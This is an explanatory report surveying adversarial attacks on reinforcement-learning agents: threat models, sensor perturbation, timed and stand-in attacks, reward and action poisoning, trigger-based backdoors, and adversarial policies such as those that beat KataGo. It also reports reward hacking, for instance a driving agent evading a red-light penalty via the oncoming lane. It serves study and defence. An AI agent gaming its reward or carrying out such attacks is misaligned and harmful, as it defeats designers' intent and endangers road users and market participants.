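# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning agents in trading and driving

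## What it means to attack a learned agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, a score goes up or down, and over millions of tries it comes to favour whatever raises the score. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play the board game Go better than any human, and have applied it to trading and driving. In an adversarial attack, someone works out when such a program behaves badly and deliberately creates those conditions to make it fail. The attacker does not always need to break into anything, and can sometimes do this by placing an ordinary order on a stock exchange or driving a car in the next lane.

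### The parts of a learned agent

A program that trades shares and a program that drives a car are both *agents*, systems that repeatedly observe their surroundings and act on them. The trading agent's *observation* might include recent prices, the shares it owns and the order book, which lists the waiting offers to buy and sell at each price. Its *actions* are to place an order, cancel one or wait. The driving agent's observation comes from cameras and other sensors, and its actions are movements of the wheel and pedals. An observation can differ from the *state*, which is how things truly are. Sensors are imprecise, as *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) notes, and no data feed shows what other traders plan to do.

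The agent also receives a *reward*, a number its designers chose to represent success. For the trader, this might be the change in the value of its holdings. For the car, it might rise as the destination gets nearer and fall when the car hits something. Training aims to maximize the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Because the sum runs over time, an attack can do its damage late. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this point about the whole field in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a slight drift in the lane can leave the current reward unchanged but greatly reduce the reward two seconds later.

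An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In most current work, the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training gradually adjusts the network's settings, called weights.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a small driving agent they trained in a simulator, on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. Ten times a second, the agent receives the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, the positions of up to 200 pieces of road, its own speed, and the next two points on its route. It then picks one of 13 steering angles and one of 7 levels of acceleration. It receives a reward of 0.25 for reaching a waypoint, a penalty of up to 1 for crossing a red light, and a penalty for colliding that increases with the car's speed. Its network has about 600,000 weights.

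This agent learned to drive without human examples, through *self-play*, which means training against copies of itself. Each episode put 32 vehicles into a square of the city 200 metres across, with the same policy driving all of them. One version went through 630 years' worth of driving in under two weeks. However, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that agents trained purely this way can settle on driving conventions that work well among themselves but are incompatible with people. Such agents have also had little practice with unfamiliar drivers, let alone hostile ones.

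### Why good averages say little about the worst case

Conventional trading software follows rules written by a programmer ("if the price falls 2%, sell"), which another programmer can read. A trained policy contains no such written rules. The policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), an early work on the subject, map raw inputs such as images directly to a probability for each action. Anyone who has the Tartu network can print all 600,000 of its weights, but there is no reason to expect any single weight to mean "stop at red". Wu and colleagues list this lack of interpretability as one reason weaknesses in learned agents are hard to detect and locate.

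Developers find out what a policy does largely by running it. Sisask and colleagues had to watch recordings of 117 stop-sign violations to find out that their agent had learned to stop only when another vehicle was approaching the intersection. In 14% of the violations, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

An agent's average-case performance is its average result over many runs in ordinary conditions, so each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A driving agent that fails in one situation out of a million may therefore have an excellent record in ordinary traffic. But if another driver can produce that situation at will, that driver can make the agent fail at any time, even though its record was accurate. Attackers look for the conditions most harmful to the agent, and its result under those conditions is its worst-case performance.

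The difference shows up in the mathematics of training. Ordinary training looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards, J(π). A designer who worries about the worst case wants something else, which Wu and colleagues write as

max_π min_δ J(π, δ), with δ drawn from a set Δ.

Here δ is a disturbance, and Δ is the set of disturbances the designer considers possible. The formula defines the policy that performs best against the disturbance in Δ that hurts it most. The choice of Δ is important because the result does not cover disturbances outside it.

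Long test runs do not by themselves show that an agent can withstand an attack. Gigaflow's developers reported that their earlier self-play driving system went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, but the traffic in that test also came from self-play. Testing against random behaviour is also a poor substitute for testing against an opponent that is trying to make the agent fail. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) set up a simulated game in which one robot tries to run past another. A blocker that moved at random won less than 1% of the time, while one trained against that particular runner won 86% of the time without ever standing up.

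Such a flaw can also go unnoticed through years of public use. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, running at superhuman settings. The same opponent loses to human amateurs. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had previously exploited the weakness.

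### Threat models

Calling an agent secure means little without specifying the adversary. A *threat model* describes what the adversary can tamper with, what access they have to the *victim* (the agent under attack), and what they want.

An adversary may be able to change what the victim observes without changing the true state, for instance by inserting a false price into a data feed or tampering with a car's sensor. It may also change the shared environment by placing a real order or parking a van, which the victim then observes correctly. An adversary with access to the training data or the rewards can do harm long before the agent goes into use. One with access to the link between the agent and its controls can change the actions themselves, so that the policy chooses gentle braking but the brakes receive another command. Wu and colleagues find that most published attacks target the agent's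 observations, environment or training data, and relatively few target rewards or actions. Theorists give the attacker broad powers. In the setting of *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a worst-case adversary may alter any component of the decision problem, including the rules by which one state follows another.

Adversaries differ in how much access they have to the victim. With *white-box* access, the adversary knows the victim's weights, as anyone who downloads a published model does. With *gray-box* access, the adversary can run the victim on chosen inputs but cannot see its internals, as the owner of a commercial copy might. With *black-box* access, the adversary can only watch the agent's behaviour in use. The literature uses these labels inconsistently, so it is safer to check what the adversary could do than to rely on the label. NIST (2025), the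 US standards institute, counts an attacker who can send queries to a model as black-box. Gleave and colleagues also used "black-box" for an adversary who could sample the victim's actions without limit, while Wang and colleagues used "gray-box" for one who could evaluate the victim's network on any input.

White-box access is often unrealistic, but designers still test against it because it gives them a worst-case evaluation, as Demontis and colleagues explain. An adversary with little access can train a substitute model that resembles the victim, develop the attack on it, and then try the attack on the real target. Developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining introduces no new faults, as Gleave and colleagues note. Freezing the model also helps an adversary, who can practise against any faults that remain.

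The adversary's least demanding goal is to make the victim fail in any way, which formally means minimizing the victim's reward. A more demanding goal is to cause a specific action or outcome, such as making a car steer the wrong way in a particular curve. In markets the natural goal is profit. By that measure, an attack that costs the victim one million dollars and the attacker two million fails, although it succeeds if the goal is damage.

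A complete threat model can be short. For example, a rival trader can place and cancel ordinary orders, sees only public market data, and wants to make money. An experiment in which the attacker knew all the policy's weights and could rewrite every price is weak evidence that this rival could succeed. It shows that the policy has a flaw, but not whether the rival could find or exploit it.

### Accidents, bugs, gamed rewards and break-ins

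Agents fail for many reasons that involve no attack. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) divides failures into intentional ones, caused by an adversary, and unintentional ones, in which the system produces an unsafe result by itself. The two kinds can look the same from the outside.

Suppose a flood closes an exchange for three days. The trading agent has never trained on a gap that long, and when the market reopens far lower, it sells everything at the bottom. This is an accident caused by *distributional shift*, the term researchers use for conditions that differ from those in training. Sisask and colleagues suspect that the same problem affected their driving agent, which sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns on maps it had not trained on, although it had room to finish. An attacker might well use the same weakness, and the failure becomes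 an attack when somebody creates the conditions on purpose.

A software bug is a mistake in ordinary code. For example, a programmer might supply a car's speed in miles per hour to a policy trained on kilometres per hour. The policy would then respond correctly to a speed of 30 km/h while the car was travelling at 48 km/h. Correcting the line of code would fix the problem without retraining. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) places coding errors among the faults of any software project and lists distributional shift and reward hacking as additional hazards of machine learning. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) cites Knight Capital's $460 million loss to show the stakes of automated trading, but that loss came from faulty conventional software, not a learned policy.

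Reward hacking, or reward gaming, happens when an agent scores well without doing what its designers intended. If the trading agent's reward is the value of its holdings at the day's closing price, for example, it can learn to buy a little of a thinly traded share just before the close, which raises the price and the stated value of its holdings. Its reward rises, but its owner could not realise the gain by selling. The Tartu agent did something similar in simulation. Its designers had modelled a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection, with a penalty for crossing it. The agent sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues attributed about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected to this behaviour.

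*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) counts both distributional shift and reward hacking as accidents, since nobody intends the harm in either. More varied training may help an agent that meets unfamiliar conditions, but an agent that games its reward needs a different reward. Further training on the old one may only make the agent better at exploiting it.

An intrusion is a break-in to the computer that runs the agent. For example, someone might steal a mechanic's password and install a program that sends its own commands to the steering. The policy is not at fault for how the car then steers, because its output no longer reaches the wheels. NIST leaves such attacks to traditional cybersecurity. Siva Kumar and colleagues observe that an attacker who feeds a model misleading inputs, by contrast, often violates no access rule, since the inputs arrive by the same route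 as everyone else's.

Some cases fit two headings. Suppose someone breaks into the trading firm's network and alters a few prices in the agent's data feed to make the agent buy, but changes nothing else. The break-in is an intrusion, but altering the prices is an *observation attack*, because the policy runs exactly as built on inputs chosen to mislead it. Better passwords might have prevented the break-in and a more robust policy might have limited the loss, so the firm needs to fix both its network security and its policy.

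### Why trading and driving are the standard examples

Most early attacks on learned agents let the attacker rewrite the victim's observations directly, which few people outside a laboratory can do. Gleave and colleagues used driving and trading to explain what is possible instead. Pedestrians and other drivers change what a car's camera records whenever they move, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Orders a trader sends to an exchange appear in the victim's data feed, but the trader cannot edit anyone else's orders. In both settings, strangers routinely supply part of the agent's input through ordinary actions.

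Other traders and drivers may also gain from the agent's mistakes. When a trading agent pays too much, the seller keeps the difference, so traders have a financial incentive to look for such errors. Gains on the road are smaller and less regular. A driver who learns that a certain kind of car always gives way can merge ahead of it, and a malicious driver may want to cause a crash or a traffic jam. Wang and colleagues warn that failures like KataGo's could have dire consequences in automated trading and autonomous vehicles. They experimented only with Go, so their results don't show that such failures occur in trading or driving.

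A flaw is harder to define in a driving agent than in a trading agent, because trading is largely a contest, while drivers mostly share an interest in arriving safely. Gleave and colleagues restricted their experiments to games with a winner and a loser because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. For example, a car that brakes for anyone who steps into the road will also brake for people who step out just to stop it, and training should not remove that behavior.

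## Changing what an agent observes or learns from

In an observation attack, an attacker might tamper with a car's sensor so that it reports a cyclist two metres to the left of where she is. The policy then picks an action that suits the false reading, and the car carries it out on the real road. Attacks on training work more slowly, by corrupting the experience an agent learns from so that the finished policy behaves badly even when its observations are accurate.

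### How a small change flips a decision

Suppose a driving agent scores two actions, "brake" and "continue", and takes whichever scores higher. At one moment, "brake" is ahead by 0.04. This gap depends on three sensor readings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It changes by 0.3 times any change in the first reading, −0.2 times any change in the second, and 0.1 times any change in the third.

An attacker who can shift each reading by up to e wants to shrink the gap. They lower the first reading, raise the second and lower the third, which changes the gap by

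−0.3e − 0.2e − 0.1e = −0.6e.

The new gap is 0.04 − 0.6e, which turns negative once e exceeds 0.04/0.6, or about 0.067. Shifting each reading by 7% of its scale therefore makes the car continue instead of braking. The direction of each shift also matters. If all three readings rose by e, the gap would grow by 0.2e and the car would still brake.

Attacks get easier as the number of inputs grows. An agent that plays Atari video games typically receives four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If every pixel had the same influence, random changes would mostly cancel out, and their combined effect would typically be 168 times that of changing a single pixel (the square root of 28,224). An attacker who chose the direction of each change so that the effects added up would get 28,224 times the effect of a single pixel, and could therefore match random noise with changes 168 times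 smaller.

A neural network is not linear, but it behaves almost as if it were when its inputs change only slightly. The multipliers are then the network's *gradient*, which anyone with the weights can calculate. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers, calculates the gradient once and shifts every input by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

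Here x is the true input, x* is the false one, and J measures how much the network's output differs from the action it originally ranked highest.

In early 2017, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* extended adversarial attacks from image classifiers to reinforcement learning. The attacks significantly reduced agents' performance regardless of the task or training algorithm, even when the changes to what the agents observed were too small to affect how a person saw the game.

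Some of the damage in early experiments may have come from noise itself. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that small random noise alone did considerable harm to Atari agents. They suspect this is because game images, unlike photographs, never contain natural noise, so the agents had no practice with it. They therefore trained their agents on noisy images before attacking them, which makes their results better evidence that the direction of the changes matters.

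### What changes when decisions come in sequence

When a reinforcement-learning agent makes a mistake, it changes its own situation and so what it observes next. An image classifier, by contrast, can mislabel one picture and still get the next one right. An agent's mistake may not reduce its total reward, or it may be disastrous much later. An attacker therefore measures an attack by how much reward the victim loses, not by how many wrong actions it takes.

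*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes attacks on an agent's observations as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The adversarial version adds a step in which an adversary picks a false observation ŝ from a set B(s) permitted for the true state s. The agent then draws its action a from its policy π(a | ŝ). The world moves to its next state from s, not from ŝ, and produces a reward.

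The set B(s) limits what the adversary can make the agent observe in state s. For a car that locates itself by satellite, B(s) might contain every position within three metres of the true one. Without some limit, the problem would be trivial, because the adversary could replace the observation with anything.

The worst total reward that a fixed policy can expect from state s satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

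where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is the reward for that move. The last term explains why the adversary must plan ahead. Suppose one false reading costs the car 1 point now. Another costs nothing now but sends the car into a lane where it will lose 20 points at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the second reading does 18 points of damage, so a worst-case adversary chooses it.

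Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary observes the true state, chooses a false observation to show the victim, and receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Because the victim's policy does not change, the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities for what follows each choice. Any standard training algorithm can then search for the attack. If the victim kept learning, the environment would change while the adversary trained, and this simple equivalence would no longer hold.

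Agents that don't use neural networks can also be vulnerable. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) solved a small grid puzzle exactly, using a table instead of a network. The agent had to reach a target and avoid traps, which it did easily without interference. When an adversary could report any neighbouring square as the agent's position, it repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. The 2020 paper has an even simpler example with three states, in which the normally best policy earns nothing under attack, while a random policy still earns some reward because it ignores its observations.

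The loss is limited if false observations can only slightly change how the policy acts. Let D be the largest change that a permitted false observation can make to the probability of any set of actions. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the worst loss in any state is at most αD, where

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (the largest single reward, in size).

This guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. The total reward cannot fall by more than 200 times the largest reward anyway, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 1%.

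### Adversaries that learn

The 2021 paper also tested learned adversaries on four simulated robots. The adversary was a neural network trained against a victim that was no longer learning, and it could shift each number in the victim's observation by at most 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the robot. A four-legged robot called Ant averaged 5,687 points over 50 runs when it was not under attack. Random noise of the same size reduced this to 5,261, the strongest earlier attack reduced it to 268, and the learned adversary reduced it to −872. The earlier attack could make a robot stop moving, whereas the learned one could make it walk away from its goal.

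This adversary had to run the victim many times but did not need its weights. This report calls that gray-box access, although Zhang and colleagues (2021) call it black-box. The adversary also needed to know the true state and the victim's reward, and to control every observation.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) found still worse cases in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They trained new agents for the same four robots and attacked them in six ways. The table shows average scores for the conventionally trained agents without an attack, under random noise and under the two most damaging attacks. SA-RL is the learned adversary of 2021, and PA-AD is a later attack.

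| Simulated robot | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

Neither attack was the worst for every robot. A developer who tested Hopper with PA-AD alone would have overestimated its worst-case score tenfold, and a seventh attack might do even more damage. Random errors of the same size lowered these agents' scores by at most 12%, as the random-noise column shows. The attack results are therefore a poor guide to how well the agents would cope with an ordinary faulty sensor, although researchers sometimes present observation attacks as a stand-in for sensor error.

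The theory has also changed. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues had proved that no single policy need be best in every state against a worst-case adversary, which suggested that performance and robustness conflict. Li and colleagues work with a smaller permitted set, containing only false observations that leave the best action unchanged. With this restriction, one policy is best both with and without an adversary. They attribute the conflict seen in practice to training, which tends to settle on policies that score well but break easily. (Agents they trained to withstand attack scored 32% to 72% less in normal conditions.)

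However, the restriction leaves out some of the most dangerous deceptions. If a tampered sensor reports an empty road when there is a lorry ahead, the car should brake, but it should continue if the road really is empty. A policy that relies only on that reading cannot act correctly in both cases.

### Attacking only the moments that matter

In the video game Pong, it hardly matters where the agent moves its paddle while the ball is on the other side of the screen. When the ball is about to arrive, one wrong movement loses the point. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this fact to attack less often. An episode of 100 steps offers 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose which steps to attack, far too many to try, so they used a shortcut based on the agent's own preferences:

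c(s) = (probability of the most preferred action) − (probability of the least preferred action).

When the ball is far away, a policy might give its three actions probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so c, the difference between the highest and lowest, is 0.01. When the ball is close, the probabilities might be 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, so c is 0.86. The attacker waits until c reaches a chosen threshold, then changes the image so that the agent takes the action it had been least likely to take.

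Lin and colleagues tested the timed attack on five Atari games, against agents trained with either of two algorithms. It reduced the reward as much as an attack on every image, but altered only about a quarter as many images. They argue that altering fewer images makes the attack harder to detect. An alarm that looks for sustained interference might miss a few altered images, though one that checks each image separately would still have a chance of detecting each one.

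The shortcut's weakness is that c measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, not how much is at stake. An agent can be confident about a choice that hardly matters, or undecided at a dangerous moment, when this attacker would wait.

Lin and colleagues also lured agents to particular states in what they call an *enchanting attack*. They trained a model to predict future game images from the current image and a series of actions. A planning program then sampled 2,000 action sequences, kept the 400 whose predicted endings were closest to the attacker's chosen state, and used these to generate better ones. The attacker altered the current image to make the agent take the first planned action, then observed the result and planned again. This worked more than 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest that someone could use the same method to steer a self-driving car into an obstacle,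 but they tested it only in games, where the attacker could alter every image and predict the next ones fairly well.

### Attacking through a stand-in

Attackers who cannot calculate the victim's gradient, or query the victim as often as they like, can develop their attack on a *stand-in model*. This often works because of *transferability*. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) explains that an input that fools one network may also fool others trained on similar data, even if their designs differ.

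The usual stand-in is a second agent trained on the victim's task. This requires access to the victim's environment, which a company may well keep private. Inkawhich and colleagues asked what an eavesdropper could do without that access. They attacked agents trained with two common algorithms, DQN and PPO, on four Atari games, and built three kinds of stand-in from what the eavesdropper could record:

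- From images and the victim's actions, they trained an "imitator" to predict which action the victim would take.
- From images and rewards, they trained an "assessor" to predict how much reward the victim would go on to collect.
- From images alone, they trained a "psychic" to predict the next image.

Attacks through the imitator did about as much damage in every game as attacks through a full second agent. The assessor generally needed larger changes to the images to do the same damage. The psychic was usually the weakest, but it did about as well as the others in Breakout, where the current image is enough to determine the next one. This was surprising because the psychic had no information about the victim's actions or goals. Inkawhich and colleagues believe that a stand-in only needs to rely on the same image features as the victim, such as the position of the ball.

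A more elaborate way of altering the images, which repeatedly refined each change to suit the stand-in, did not help much. The researchers suspect that it exploited quirks of the stand-in that the victim did not share. They also used stand-ins to time attacks, by predicting the next image for every possible action and estimating the reward that would follow. The attacker struck when these estimates differed widely. This worked markedly better than striking at random moments, but worse than timing attacks with a full second agent.

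Copying a deployed victim may be harder than copying an Atari agent, because an imitator needs matching pairs of observations and actions. Someone who drives behind an autonomous car can film roughly what it faces and how it responds. A rival trader sees the public order book, but the victim's decisions may also depend on its holdings and private forecasts. If the exchange publishes orders without names, the rival may not know which orders are the victim's.

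### Corrupting what the agent learns from

Behzadan and Munir distinguish attacks on a finished model from *poisoning*, which manipulates the data during training. In reinforcement learning, the attacker can corrupt the rewards, the recorded observations or the actions.

A false reward makes a bad action look good. Suppose a trading agent is learning whether to sell shares quickly or slowly. Selling quickly earns an average reward of 1.0 and selling slowly earns 0.8. If an attacker adds 2 points to 10% of the rewards recorded for selling slowly, their average rises by 0.2 and the two methods appear equally good. If the attacker alters more than 10%, the agent learns to sell slowly. In general, for the attack to succeed, the share of rewards altered multiplied by the false bonus must exceed the true difference in average reward.

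False rewards also affect earlier decisions. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action that follows. With γ = 0.99, a false bonus of 1 point adds about 0.6 to the estimated value of a decision 50 steps earlier, if that decision reliably leads to the bonus. Zhang and colleagues (2021) cite several studies in which an attacker manipulates rewards during training to make the agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen.

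Poisoning an agent's observations leaves the rewards unchanged but attaches them to false situations. Inkawhich and colleagues recount that Behzadan and Munir did this in 2017, using altered images to corrupt the training of an agent learning Pong. How long the damage lasts depends on the algorithm. DQN stores past experiences and repeatedly draws random samples from them, so one poisoned record can affect training many times. PPO makes several updates from each batch of experience and then typically discards it, so an attacker has to keep supplying poisoned data. Demontis and colleagues describe *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from existing records. Such an agent cannot discover that the records are wrong by trying an action.

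A *backdoor* is harmful behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one in a driving agent, an attacker could add a particular sticker to a small share of the training images and record a high reward for accelerating in those images only. Training would then push the policy towards accelerating when the sticker is visible and driving normally otherwise. Demontis and colleagues include backdoors among attackers' goals, along with target policies that apply only to some observations.

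Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors, just as it is at finding other rare failures. If something resembling the trigger occurs naturally in one out of 10 million situations, a test covering one million situations has only about a 10% chance of including it.

An attacker can also tamper with actions during training. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) places an attacker between the agent and its environment. The attacker lets through any action close to a target policy and replaces any other action with a very bad one. The agent attributes the resulting poor reward to the action it chose, so over time it learns that only actions close to the target policy work.

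In the version where the attacker has the least information, it sees the states, actions and rewards but does not know the agent's algorithm or the rules of the environment, so it has to discover which replacement actions are bad. It divides the range of possible actions in two, tries each half, and keeps subdividing the parts that seem to give the worst results. The attacker has to intervene less as the agent chooses acceptable actions more often.

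Luo and colleagues tested this on a simulated slider on a rail and a simulated vehicle on a flat surface, and counted how often the trained agent's action fell within the attacker's accepted range. For the slider, agents trained with PPO or DDPG did so at least 98.6% of the time. For the vehicle, TD3 gave a similar result, but DDPG reached only 71% to 73%. Each episode lasted only 10 steps, and a single number described the slider's state, so the results show that the method can work, but not that an attacker could search the possible actions of a full driving system as easily.

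### Which attacks an outsider could carry out

Outsiders such as rival traders and pedestrians can rarely edit an agent's inputs directly, so most adversaries can't use the attacks with the most dramatic results. The learned adversary that turned Ant around, for example, had to know the true state and rewrite the readings at every step. Stand-in models only replace knowledge of the victim, so Inkawhich and colleagues still assume that the attacker can alter the victim's inputs.

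An employee, a data supplier or an intruder can have that access. Inkawhich and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, which sends back commands over a separate channel. An intruder who controls the commands can steer the vehicle directly, so they don't need to alter images. Altering images makes sense for someone who can reach only the camera link, or who wants a crash to look like the agent's own mistake.

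Outsiders can also leave the agent's data accurate but change what it records, by altering the road scene or by placing orders that mislead other traders, as in spoofing. This gives them far less control than editing pixels or prices. A sticker on a sign can't be adjusted as the car approaches, and other traders may respond to an order before the victim does.

The objection is weaker for attacks on training when the agent learns from strangers' behaviour. An agent retrained on market data learns from everyone's orders, including an attacker's. A firm may also calculate rewards from prices that the attacker can move, even though the attacker cannot edit the rewards themselves. The main protection is the amount of other data. A US stock exchange is open for 390 minutes a day, so distorting prices for 10 minutes on one day affects about 0.01% of a year's trading. In the selling example, an attacker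 who corrupted that share of the data would need a false bonus of almost 2,000 points to overcome a difference of 0.2.

A large dataset gives much less protection against a backdoor, because an attacker who invents a pattern of orders that nobody else uses supplies nearly all the examples of it. The attacker could repeatedly place these orders and then push the price up, until agents retrained on the data had learned to buy when the pattern appears. They could then place the orders once more and sell. This would be expensive, because the attacker has to move the price each time and cannot stop other traders from profiting. Those traders might also notice the pattern, and a regulator might treat the trades as manipulation. The attack is possible on a thinly traded share but much less plausible on a heavily traded one.

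Strangers have less influence over fleet recordings. They can stage a scene in front of a passing car, but they do not choose which recordings the developer keeps or how it calculates the rewards. If the developer mainly keeps unusual events, staged scenes will make up a larger share of the training data than of the driving. People with access to the recordings pose a greater risk. If customers own the cars, one of them could tamper with a camera, but a single car in a fleet of 1,000 would supply only about 0.1% of the data. A contractor who prepares the recordings could insert the same trigger into images from every car. Action tampering of the kind Luo and colleagues studied does not apply to an agent that learns only from recordings, because it changes what happens when the agent acts. An attacker would have to gain access to the simulator or test vehicle where the agent trains.

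## Beating an agent with permitted moves

Outsiders can also attack an agent through how they act in front of it. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to make one particular victim fail, using only actions the setting allows. Most of the evidence comes from games, where those actions are the legal moves.

### What a perfect opponent could win

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors and chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Against someone who always plays paper, the agent loses with rock, draws with paper and wins with scissors, so it averages 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 points a game. No policy does better against this agent than always playing paper, so that is the *best response* to it.

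If both players instead choose among the three moves with equal probability, neither can gain by changing policy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of policies a *Nash equilibrium*. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average result at equilibrium is the *value* of the game, which here is zero. A policy's *exploitability* is the gap between that value and what the policy earns against its best response:

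exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b(π)),

where v* is the value of the game and b(π) is the best response to π. For the agent above, this is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1.

Games against ordinary opponents rarely reveal the agent's weakness. If an opponent plays paper with probability p and scissors with probability s, the agent averages 0.1 × (s − p) points a game. Against a uniformly random opponent, s equals p and the agent breaks even on average, however many games they play. Against an opponent who plays paper 35% of the time and scissors 31%, the agent loses an average of only 0.004 points a game, and a tester would need about 170,000 games to distinguish that from bad luck. Against someone who always plays paper, about 280 games would be enough. Opponents who favour scissors lose to the agent on average, so the results from a mixed group tend to cancel out.

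Strong opponents can miss a weakness too. A player who follows the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) give a less obvious example from Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent and matched it against a nearly optimal player, which won only 30% of what a best response could have won. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than one that chose its actions at random.

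Computing an exact best response requires working through every situation that can arise. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ of them, so researchers hold the victim's policy fixed and train an adversary against it. The adversary's winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, so an attack can prove that a weakness exists but can't prove that there is none. In a simplified form of Texas hold'em, the adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained against a player who calls every bet won only 69% of what was available, even though always calling is an obvious flaw.

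Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a flaw is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure sequence of moves is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also considering how much training the adversary needed.

### Opponents that win lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked robots that another team had trained by self-play in a physics simulator for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about 8 hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw, and had no access to the victim's weights.

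The adversary won 86% of matches in the runner-and-blocker game, while an ordinary blocker won 47%. The adversary lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. In a simulated penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper also never stood up. A blocker that applied no force to its joints won less than 1% of matches against the runner, so lying down isn't a good strategy in itself.

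The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary also did poorly when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because a four-legged body gives the adversary fewer joint positions it can use to influence what the victim observes, but the two kinds of robot also differ in other ways.

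To find out how the adversary was winning, "Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning" replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value typical of the start of a match, and left everything else unchanged. Ordinary blockers then won 78% of matches instead of 47%, as expected against a runner that cannot see them. But the adversary's win rate fell from 86% to about 1%.

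The adversary used the same policy whether or not the runner could see its position. If it had been winning by getting in the runner's way, hiding its position would not have helped the runner. The adversary therefore won by affecting what the runner observed, and the runner could still run well. The test does not show what went wrong inside the runner's network. Blinding the runner is not a defence, because ordinary blockers then beat it more often. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help, but the runner had not learned to ignore a strange pose.

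### Two ways to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

For any position, KataGo's network estimates the chance of winning and gives a probability for each possible next move. KataGo can choose a move directly from these probabilities, or first search through possible continuations and evaluate them with the network. Each step of this search is a *visit*. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest version at the time played like a weak professional without search, and that with more than about 128 visits per move it played better than any human.

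The adversary had gray-box access to KataGo. It started as a small network with random weights and trained by playing against KataGo, whose weights were frozen. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so training began against early versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won often enough. Later stages also gave KataGo more search.

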